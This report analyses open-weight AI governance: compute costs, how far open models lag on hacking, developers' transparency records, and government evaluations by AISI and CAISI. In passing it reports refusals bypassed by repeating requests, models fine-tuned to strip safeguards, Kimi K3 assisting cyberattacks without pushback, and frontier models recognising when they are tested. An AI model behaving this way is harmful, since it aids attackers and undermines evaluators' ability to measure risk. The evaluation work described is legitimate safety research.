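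The lower comparison is still more worrying than it looks, because an internet project could matter without matching the closed frontier. The best open models use much less computation, and Folding@home's total is about twice what DeepSeek needed for V4-Pro. Spreading training over many machines is less efficient. Epoch AI extrapolates from small experiments that a run over 10,000 machines might need six times as much computation for the same result. Even with that inefficiency, a network the size of Folding@home could train something like DeepSeek-V3 in about 100 days. However, nobody has shown that such a large run would work, and people volunteered their computers to Folding@home for medical research, which might be an easier cause to recruit for.

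Epoch AI concludes that if enforcement depends on training taking place in large data centres, the rules can reach only models that people cannot train over the internet.

### Starting from published weights

An independent developer can spend much less by starting with a model that a company has already paid to train. DeepSeek used only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours on post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Those hours cost $10,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumes. Eight chips could supply them in 26 days, compared with 40 years for the full training run, although a model as large as V3 would need more than eight chips just to hold it.

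Post-training can improve a model a lot. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 has the same design as GLM-5.2 and differs only in having more post-training. It did 50% better on Z.ai's internal test of coding agents. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 had much the same starting point as Z.ai's engineers.

However, they did not have the engineers. Z.ai built software to generate realistic programming exercises, some of which took the model days to finish, and a separate AI agent to check that each exercise had a solution. Post-training has also come to need more compute since DeepSeek-V3. The K2-Horizon team used 330 billion tokens in one part of post-training for their largest model. By the formula, that would take eight H100s almost half a year. An individual is therefore more likely to adapt a strong model to a narrow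 purpose than to make it better than its maker's next version.

Groups can also share this work over the internet, which is easier than sharing the work of training a model from scratch. For its INTELLECT-2 project, the start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to continue training QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba's Qwen team had published. The machines mostly produced practice answers, which they could do without constantly exchanging weights.

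Training a model from scratch to a given level of ability is also taking less computation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller model in the V4 series, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations by the formula, a quarter less than V3. Yet in DeepSeek's tests, its base model beat that of V3.2, an improved successor to V3, on most benchmarks. A few months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described a base model with 8 or 16 billion active parameters, depending on how it runs, that performed on a par with V4-Pro's, which has 49 billion. If the two were trained on similar amounts of text, the computation fell by a factor of three to six.

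Cheaper training does not necessarily bring an independent developer closer to the frontier, because large companies can use the same methods and spend more. But some dangers depend on what a model can do, regardless of how it compares with the best models. A model that can help someone attack a hospital's network can still do so after better models appear, and each year more people can afford to train a model that capable.

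### How far behind the published models are

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that someone who downloads one of the best open-weight models gets hacking capabilities similar to those of the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

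AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest 18 needed a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight would usually need a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

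For the second test, AISI used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One range imitates a company network with about 20 machines and requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking even at release. The estimate of four to seven months therefore applies to the best open model, and V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks.

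AISI trusts the ranges less than the narrow tasks because it has only a few of them, and because when a model gets stuck, it is hard to tell whether it lacks a hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. The ranges have no active defenders, so a good score does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. This matters less for the lag, since open and closed models faced the same undefended networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The results cover only hacking. For general ability, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the lag at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

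It is unclear whether the gap is still closing. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the successor to the best open model in AISI's tests, trails by six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The index differs from AISI's tests, so the two figures don't show that the gap has grown. But closed models had jumped ahead in April with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI had warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would make the same jump.

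An independent developer would need decades to build such a model alone, though, so even seven months is a short wait. The model is also cheap to use. One long run on a cyber range cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5, and AISI estimates it would cost $1.19 with V4-Pro at DeepSeek's prices. V4-Pro sometimes refused the narrow tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

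### Where the objection holds

Thacker's objection is right about independent developers who modify other people's models, but not about those trying to build frontier models from scratch. Someone can download GLM-5.2, retrain it on a rented server and share the result with friends, and no government would learn of it unless one of them talked. Building a frontier model from scratch takes more computation than individuals can get, and the volunteer networks that might one day supply it have so far worked in public and produced models years behind the frontier.

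Public and non-profit teams can build models near the frontier, but they are the least likely to hide them. Marin, for example, has a public web page that shows how it is training its model, and a government with further questions knows whom to contact.

Only companies have both the means to train the strongest open models and a commercial reason to keep details private. The Chinese government knows where to find Alibaba and DeepSeek, but a foreign government may know much less about their work before they release a model. A small new company with $6 million and a few thousand rented chips could also repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run before many officials had heard of the company.

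## Have open developers kept their transparency promises?

Open developers have a mixed record, and it is worst among the companies that depend most on open weights. By December 2025, eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not published the safety frameworks they promised, and at least six of them publish the weights of their models. The leading closed developers have published their frameworks, although several have since weakened the commitments in them.

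Nearly all the evidence comes from outsiders who score what companies publish. The scores measure whether a document exists and what it contains, but not whether the company follows it. A company that informs its government in private usually gets no credit for it.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded fifteen AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on testing, security and openness, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. Two researchers independently answered every question for all sixteen companies, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team discussed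 the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. The paper gives Palantir full marks for this in one place but not in another, and the average would be 23% if Palantir received them. The next lowest average was 34%, for the commitment to reward outsiders who find flaws.

One question is whether a company shares information with government beyond what it tells the public, which comes close to Thacker's worry about developers and their governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed, because they had agreements that let the US government's testing institute examine their models. There was no public evidence that the other fourteen, most of them large firms with legal departments, shared such information.

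Wang and colleagues did not compare open with closed developers, and many of the sixteen release some models openly and keep others closed. Meta, IBM, Nvidia, Cohere and Stability AI were among the better-known companies publishing model weights at the time. These five averaged 50% and the other eleven averaged 55%, but with so few companies that gap is too small to mean much.

The five did better than the rest on reporting to the public, averaging 74% to the others' 60%. They described what their models could do and what people should not use them for, but only Meta published safety evaluations. They averaged 10% on rewards for finding flaws, compared with 45% for the others. Open developers may feel less need for such schemes because anyone can examine their models without asking, but a researcher who finds a serious flaw still needs someone to report it to.

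The score for protecting weights is a little unfair to open developers. All five got zero, although the commitment covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights and anyone can download the weights they release. The researchers were more lenient about watermarking, automatically passing companies that make no images or audio. Without the three questions on protecting weights, Meta's score would rise from 67% to 74%. The questions are still relevant to open developers, however, because they have weights to protect before release.

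Meta also disagreed with the researchers about what counts as sharing information. Meta said it had kept that commitment by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits. The researchers counted this as public reporting and gave credit for sharing only when a company passed on non-public information. Their reading seems closer to the purpose of the commitment, because a company that has found a new way around its safeguards may not want to announce it publicly. But the White House never defined what would be enough, so Meta could defend its own reading.

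Resources seem to matter more than openness. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Meta, a member, scored well above the other four companies that publish model weights.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by February 2025. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, studied three such documents in August 2024. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

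Most of the documents set thresholds, as pledged in Seoul, usually for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and for the automation of AI research. Meta's framework, for instance, includes a scenario in which small groups with little skill carry out complex chemical and biological work. Meta assesses how far a model would uniquely enable such a scenario, and promises to stop development if the risk is critical and Meta cannot reduce it.

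The twelve differ a good deal in substance. METR looked for nine elements and found all of them in six frameworks, including those of Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all publish the weights of some models. The gaps are in important places:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, of 12 | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
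| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Naver, Cohere and Nvidia published frameworks without the thresholds that are central to the Seoul pledge. Cohere's framework focuses on more everyday harms, such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. That may suit a company selling to businesses, but it doesn't provide the account of severe risks that the signatories promised.

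Under eleven of the frameworks, developers respond to dangerous abilities partly by guarding the model's weights more closely. An open developer can do this only until it releases the weights, so if it follows such a framework, it will eventually have to keep some model closed.

The eight signatories missing from the list are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. All except Inflection and Samsung are established publishers of model weights. Some have a reasonable excuse, since the pledge covers only frontier models. IBM's Granite 3.3, for example, is small by current standards, so IBM could say that it has no models to which a framework would apply.

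Z.ai has less excuse, because its GLM models are among the most capable that anyone can download. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, found no framework from Z.ai or Mistral sixteen months after the deadline.

### What companies tell the public

IBM shows that a company can be open about how it built a model without having a safety framework. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored IBM at 95 out of 100, the highest mark in the index's three editions.

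The index has 100 yes-or-no questions. Thirty-four are about what went into a model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 are about the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 are about what happens after release. The researchers approached 23 companies and scored 13 on their leading models as of May 2025. Seven companies supplied their own reports. For the other six, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, the researchers searched public documents, with help from an AI agent and a Chinese speaker. Two people scored each answer, and the companies could then dispute the results.

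Five of the 13 companies had published the weights of the model in question. They averaged 50, while the eight with closed models averaged 35. The open average is misleading because IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, which scored 66, raise it. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and Meta's score comes to 31. The median open developer scored 32, lower than the closed median of 37.

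Open developers were most transparent about what went into their models. Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta disclosed how much data they had used, as did only one closed developer. DeepSeek also explained more about its computing than any company except IBM and Writer, a closed developer that sells to businesses. Only IBM released code that lets outsiders both train and run its model. It also answered every question about data, including whether a third party has access to it.

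The questions about risk are closer to the disclosures requested in the safety agreements, and the famous open developers did badly on them. Alibaba met the criteria for none of the five questions, DeepSeek and Meta for one each, and Anthropic and OpenAI for three each. IBM met all five and AI21 met three, and both publish weights, so doing so evidently doesn't prevent a company from reporting on risks. The biggest open developers either chose not to report or had little to report.

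They also had less reason to. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses, as IBM and AI21 do, were much more transparent than the rest, probably because business customers want to know what they are building on. A hobbyist who downloads Qwen for free has no contract to negotiate and can't insist on a risk report.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and Meta's and Mistral's scores fell the most, by 29 and 37 points. Much of the drop may come from a harder test, because 55 of the 100 questions were new. Mistral had also written its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and the researchers scored it on a closed model. Some companies did become more secretive, however. AI21 disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

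Several Seoul signatories did not take part in the exercise. Z.ai did not reply to the researchers, and 01.ai, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. One of the ten companies that stayed out said its team was too busy to prepare a report.

The index also leaves out non-profits and universities, because their practices differ from those of companies. As a result, the most open developers have no score. Ai2 and the K2-Horizon team publish their training data, which would earn them points on some of the questions that companies fail most often. They might do less well on questions about misuse after release, since they have few ways to observe it.

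### Safety grades for the Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute assesses more broadly how responsibly a company behaves. Its researchers gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded companies in the areas they knew about, deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

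No company got a grade higher than C+. Of the Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D-, while DeepSeek got an F. Mistral, the only European company, came last. Meta's D+ was the best grade among companies known for open weights, but the experts judged Muse Spark rather than a Llama model. DeepSeek's grade is slightly out of date because the evidence concerned V3.2 rather than the V4 series.

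| Company | Model in the 2025 transparency index | Transparency score | Signed at Seoul | Safety framework | Safety grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 (open) | 95 | Yes | None listed | Not graded |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 (open) | 66 | No | None listed | Not graded |
| DeepSeek | R1 (open) | 32 | No | No | F |
| Meta | Llama 4 (open) | 31 | Yes | Yes | D+ |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 (open) | 26 | No | No | D- |
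| Z.ai | Not scored | – | Yes | No | D- |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 (closed) | 46 | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 (closed) | 41 | Yes | Yes | C |
| OpenAI | o3 (closed) | 35 | Yes | Yes | C |
| Mistral | Medium 3 (closed) | 18 | Yes | No | F |
| xAI | Grok 3 (closed) | 14 | Yes | Yes | F |

The safety index puts open developers at a disadvantage on one indicator, which measures whether a developer stops people from removing safeguards by fine-tuning. This is very hard once the weights are public. But the indicator is in the section on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba got their best grade, a C-. They failed the section on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities, outside review and rewards for finding flaws. An open developer could do all of this before publishing a model.

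Z.ai was more forthcoming than the other two. It completed the institute's survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported. The reviewers credited Z.ai with having some arrangements for responding to incidents, and Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about how its models misbehave.

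The grades may underrate how much Chinese companies tell their own government. Chinese rules require providers to remove unlawful AI-generated content, retrain the model if necessary and report the matter to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of these rules so that they would not judge every company by Western norms. Still, the reporting duty mostly covers illegal content, and a report to the Chinese government doesn't help British officials who want to know whether a model can assist a cyberattack.

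Location explains less about who reported under the G7's code of conduct. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted reports, while Meta, Mistral and the three Chinese companies had not. The institute noted that the Chinese companies are outside the G7, but Meta and Mistral are both based in G7 countries.

### Did signing change what companies do?

A company that keeps a promise may only be doing what it would have done anyway. Anthropic is the clearest case. According to METR, it published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, eight months before it and fifteen other companies promised at Seoul to write one.

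The White House commitments show a similar pattern. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, later averaged 69%. The eight that signed in September averaged 45%, although they had only two months less to act and both groups had more than fifteen months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to what the commitments required. They did not measure what companies were doing before signing, so their scores can't show whether this is right.

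Among companies known for open weights, signing the Seoul pledge seems to have made little difference. Z.ai, which signed, scored 0.88 on the safety index, where an A is worth 4, and Alibaba, which didn't, scored 0.87. Mistral signed and scored 0.33, below DeepSeek, which didn't sign and scored 0.47. None of the four has a framework. Four companies are far too few to prove anything, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had signed China's domestic pledge. But if the Seoul pledge had a strong effect on open developers, these comparisons should show some sign of it.

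The best evidence on the other side is the increase in frameworks, from the three that METR studied in 2024 to twelve at the end of 2025. Naver, G42 and Nvidia probably would not all have written one in that time if nobody had asked. However, laws were also coming. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and the EU's code of practice asks for measurable levels of risk. The Future of Life Institute observed that companies published fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached.

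Voluntary pledges arguably deserve some credit for those laws. A few companies tried out thresholds, the Seoul signatories adopted them, and legislators then had working examples to copy. The California law's wording on defining and assessing thresholds for catastrophic risk, as quoted by METR, closely resembles what companies had already promised. If the pledge mainly served to prepare for legislation, its poor record among open developers is less of a failure, provided the legislation applies to them.

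Outside scoring can also make companies disclose more. After seeing their first scores in the transparency index, companies on average clarified or corrected 19 answers and gained about ten points. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their weights, and Wan and colleagues say that the index prompted some of these disclosures. This works only on companies that care about their score, and interest is falling. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers approached them fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

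### Companies that rewrite their promises

The main objection to the frameworks is that companies write the terms and can change them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came too close to a dangerous limit. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

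Three of these four are the best-graded companies in the index, so closed developers have not kept their promises perfectly. They published their promises and then loosened them, which the Seoul pledge allows if a company explains the change. Z.ai and Mistral have not published any such promises. Outsiders can at least compare Anthropic's old text with its new one and criticize the changes, as the reviewers did.

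Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI, from American rules on medical devices to the EU's AI Act, and judges the voluntary commitments of leading developers to be the weakest design. Rost gives two plausible reasons why the most capable systems are hard to govern. Overseers may be less able to judge them, or the arrangements may be weaker by design, as when companies make their own commitments voluntary. Six cases cannot show which explanation is right. One person assigned all the ratings, and Rost offers the results as hypotheses. Governments helped draft the Seoul pledge, but the companies wrote their own thresholds for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

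In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that no amount of publishing would fully solve this problem. Readers can't tell whether a company's report softened or left out bad results, and some details have to stay confidential for good reasons. They propose independent auditors who would see internal records, interview staff and publish their conclusions, much as accountants do for a company's finances. The proposal covers developers up to a year behind the best models, which would include the makers of the leading open-weight models. Unlike a test of the downloaded model, an audit could show what the developer knew before release and who approved it. The cost might be a serious obstacle for a small company, and someone would have to persuade DeepSeek to give auditors access.

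### Developers who signed nothing

The study of the White House commitments covers only companies that made them, so it cannot show how other developers behave or whether signatories behave better. The two indices include some companies that did not sign at Seoul, but only those the researchers considered prominent enough. Moonshot makes one of the strongest open-weight models but is in neither index, and nobody has measured its disclosures by the same standard as DeepSeek's or Meta's.

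A low score also doesn't show whether DeepSeek, for example, tested a model for dangerous abilities and kept the results private or never ran the tests, because the indices measure only what a company publishes. The difference matters to a government deciding how to respond, since it would need to give the company a reason to share results in the first case and get it to start testing in the second.

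Independent developers have no comparable score. The nearest evidence is the count of unlicensed models on Hugging Face that White and colleagues cite. It suggests that many people upload models without much paperwork, but it is weak evidence about safety. A licence sets out what others may do with a model, and a careful developer could describe every test in detail but forget to add a licence. The count also weights an abandoned experiment the same as a model with millions of downloads.

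Most of these people have not broken a promise, since no individual or volunteer group has signed the Seoul pledge. Thacker may still be right that they would tell their governments very little if asked. Mistral and Z.ai, which did sign, are better evidence that an open developer can break a promise to governments.

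## Does publishing the weights make disclosure to governments unnecessary?

A government can download Kimi K3 and test what it can do without asking Moonshot. This is the best reply to Thacker's objection, because a developer who refuses to talk to officials has still given them the model. Testing works well for learning a model's abilities but badly for learning most of the other things governments have asked developers to disclose. It also tends to start after the weights are public, when it is too late to affect the decision to release them.

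### The argument from verifiability

Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that open-weight models are an unusually promising place for the United States and China to begin cooperating on AI. A government that wants to check a rival's closed model has to trust the developer or agree on special arrangements for inspecting it. If the weights are public, researchers in Beijing and Washington can examine the same file and see whether it meets a standard. Loke and Casper suggest starting with a working group of technical and policy experts, which might later write shared standards for high-risk open models.

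Loke and Casper also warn that China and the United States may each be tempted to use safety standards against the other. Chinese policymakers value open models partly because they weaken the effect of American chip restrictions, while American officials worry about Chinese leadership in open models. Each government would therefore have a reason to find fault with the other's models and judge its own leniently.

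Other supporters of openness make a broader case. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University gathered more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco to discuss open AI and safety. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report the group's conclusions in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. They argue that openness can make AI safer because outsiders can examine models independently, many people can work on fixes, and people from different cultures can take part in oversight. They also borrow an argument from computer security. According to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, most security specialists think that publishing tools attackers could also use does more good than harm, partly because attackers often get hold of such tools anyway.

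That comparison seems stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, since a software company can fix a flaw much faster than a country can develop and distribute a vaccine. The group was also not neutral, because it included people from Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Mozilla. But François and colleagues openly acknowledge that defences are limited for AI agents that encounter malicious instructions. They also found few good safety tests for languages other than English or for models that handle images and sound. Public weights allow anyone to run tests, but more good tests still have to be written for these uses.

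Outsiders can do a lot of testing without the weights by sending questions to a closed model and studying its answers. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that researchers who used closed models did almost nothing else with them. Most studies that involved fine-tuning a model or examining its internal workings needed the weights. Fine-tuning is especially important to governments because it shows what a model could do for someone who has removed its refusals.

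Testers of closed models also depend on the company's goodwill. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The non-profit SaferAI had a related problem when it compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 attempted every hacking and biology task, but Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. These refusals may well make Claude safer to offer to the public, but they also make it harder for outsiders to test.

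Not quite every government could test a model itself, even with the weights published. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, which is more than eight of Nvidia's H200 chips can hold. Almost any state could afford to rent enough chips for a few weeks, but it would probably find it harder to hire people who can design a convincing test of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

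### What governments have found

The best-known government test of an open developer's model is the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. The two institutes tested only the model's hacking ability.

ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests a model on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches. At the final stage, the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The institutes also used AISI's simulated company network, which has 32 sequential steps.

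| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into a complete takeover, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The scores come from NIST, except the US average on ExploitBench, which comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 clearly outperformed the other Chinese model and trailed the leaders. It completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own once someone had given it a way in, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

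This assessment supports the verifiability argument less than it first appears to. Kimi K3's weights were not yet public, so the institutes had to test a hosted version, and the hosting limited them to a selection of their tests. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone and is more uncertain than their estimates for other models. UK AISI planned to test K3 in the same way as other open models once its weights were released. The American models in the comparison had their safeguards switched off, which presumably required their developers' help.

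CAISI's work on DeepSeek is a better example of what public weights make possible. CAISI first evaluated the company's models in 2025 and found that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. It also criticized their censorship. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4-Pro on cloud chips it controlled, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and had committed to the list before seeing the results.

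To combine the scores, CAISI treated the models like students who have taken the same exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4-Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

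CAISI concluded that V4-Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, a model released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4-Pro had looked about equal to models only two months old. The difference came largely from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. V4-Pro scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, where GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private software test that CAISI had built, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

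A foreign government can therefore correct a developer's claims about its own model, as Loke and Casper hoped. DeepSeek or the Chinese government can in turn rerun the public tests CAISI used on the same weights, but nobody outside CAISI can rerun its private software test. CAISI has a good reason to keep that test private, since a model that has seen the answers in training will score too well. But CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, and Chinese officials would have to take its most unfavourable results on trust. A shared set of private tests that both countries helped to write might solve this, and work on it could start in Loke and Casper's working group.

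DeepSeek's disclosures were still useful to CAISI. CAISI first reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. If DeepSeek had published no scores or recommended settings, CAISI would have found it harder to tell a weak model from a faulty installation.

### What the weights reveal

The safety agreements and the laws that followed them call for much more than measuring what a model can do. The table covers each of the main transparency demands.

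| What governments ask about | Do the weights reveal it? | What the developer still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Fully in principle, given enough testing | Recommended settings and software for running the model |
| Training data | Partly | Sources, selection and filtering |
| The developer's own test results | Not at all | What it tested, when, and what it found before release |
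| Plans for severe risks | Not at all | Thresholds, and what the developer will do if a model reaches one |
| Security | Partly | How the company protects its systems and unreleased weights |
| Incidents | Not at all | Reports of misuse, accidents and thefts that it knows about |
| Unreleased models | Not at all | Their existence, abilities and planned release |

Even the entry for capabilities slightly overstates what testing can show. A test shows the minimum a model can do, and a better tester might get more out of it. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which can distort the results. With the weights, a tester can at least fine-tune the model to look for abilities that ordinary questions miss.

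Kimi K3 also shows that tests can establish little about training data. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder thought K3's hacking scores supported the accusation. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few good examples of hacking. K3 is weaker at hacking than at general tasks. This explanation is plausible, but Moonshot might have put less effort into hacking. Access to the weights would not settle the matter, but Moonshot's training records probably would.

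Publishing the weights lets governments test a model's security, but not its developer's. Anyone with the weights can try to trick the model into ignoring its instructions or helping with a crime. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes tests of safeguards and security, with mixed results. But no test of GLM-5.2 could show whether Z.ai protects its next model from theft. Such protection is closer to what companies promised at Seoul.

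Unreleased models may be the most serious gap. Companies known for open weights also withhold the weights of some models. Alibaba, for example, offers the "-plus" tier of Qwen only as a service, according to *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a comparison of AI agents. The benchmark's launch announcement had mistakenly listed one of these models as open. If Alibaba trained something much more dangerous than its published models, the published weights would not reveal it. A government would have to ask the company about such a model, as it would with a closed developer.

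A developer may know of few incidents involving downloaded copies of its model, but it might still hear from customers or notice abuse of the version it hosts. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of hosted models as a clue to what people are doing with downloaded ones.

The table looks different for an independent developer who fine-tunes Qwen and publishes the result. This developer usually has no unreleased frontier model or safety plan to disclose. A government can download the derivative and test it, so it would mainly lack information about the training data. Public weights therefore answer Thacker's objection better for hobbyists than for companies, as long as the hobbyist publishes the model and somebody examines it. Qwen alone has more than 170,000 derivatives, and no institute will examine more than a few. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*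 (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards. Governments would need a way to identify the dangerous ones, such as download counts or tips from the hosting platform.

### Testing after release

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation on 12 December, more than five weeks later. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July, 22 days later. During those 22 days, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which CAISI thought was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world.

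A developer that learns of a serious problem in a closed model after release can add a filter or withdraw the model. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, that it can do neither once the weights are public. A government that tests a model only after release therefore has fewer options if the model is open, even though open models are easier to test.

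Kimi K3 was a partial exception because Moonshot offered it as a hosted service 11 days before publishing the weights. The two institutes tested it in that interval and published their findings four days before the weights were released. They found that K3 would help with cyberattacks and could sometimes carry one out alone. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July anyway (Callahan, 2026, *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*). It had set that date in advance, and the institutes' assessment did not call for a delay. An early test helps only if a bad result could change what the developer does, so the developer or a regulator must decide beforehand what counts as bad enough.

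Late testing can still help hospitals and banks learn what kinds of attack to prepare for, and help companies learn which models are risky to build on. Governments also get some advance notice from closed models, because AISI estimates that the best open models reach similar hacking abilities four to seven months later. An institute that finds a worrying ability in a closed model can reasonably expect to see it in a downloadable one within a year. This helps governments plan defences, but they still won't know which developer will release such a model first or whether that developer has checked for the ability.

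### OpenAI's tests before release

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could deliberately make the model. Developers had usually estimated the risk of an open-weight model by measuring how often it refused dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method is flawed because it measures the model as released, while a determined attacker would alter it first.

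The researchers, all from OpenAI, took the role of an attacker with expert knowledge, good data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model further so that it would stop refusing requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They did not publish the altered versions and described their methods only in general terms.

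They compared the results with those of three open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and those of OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

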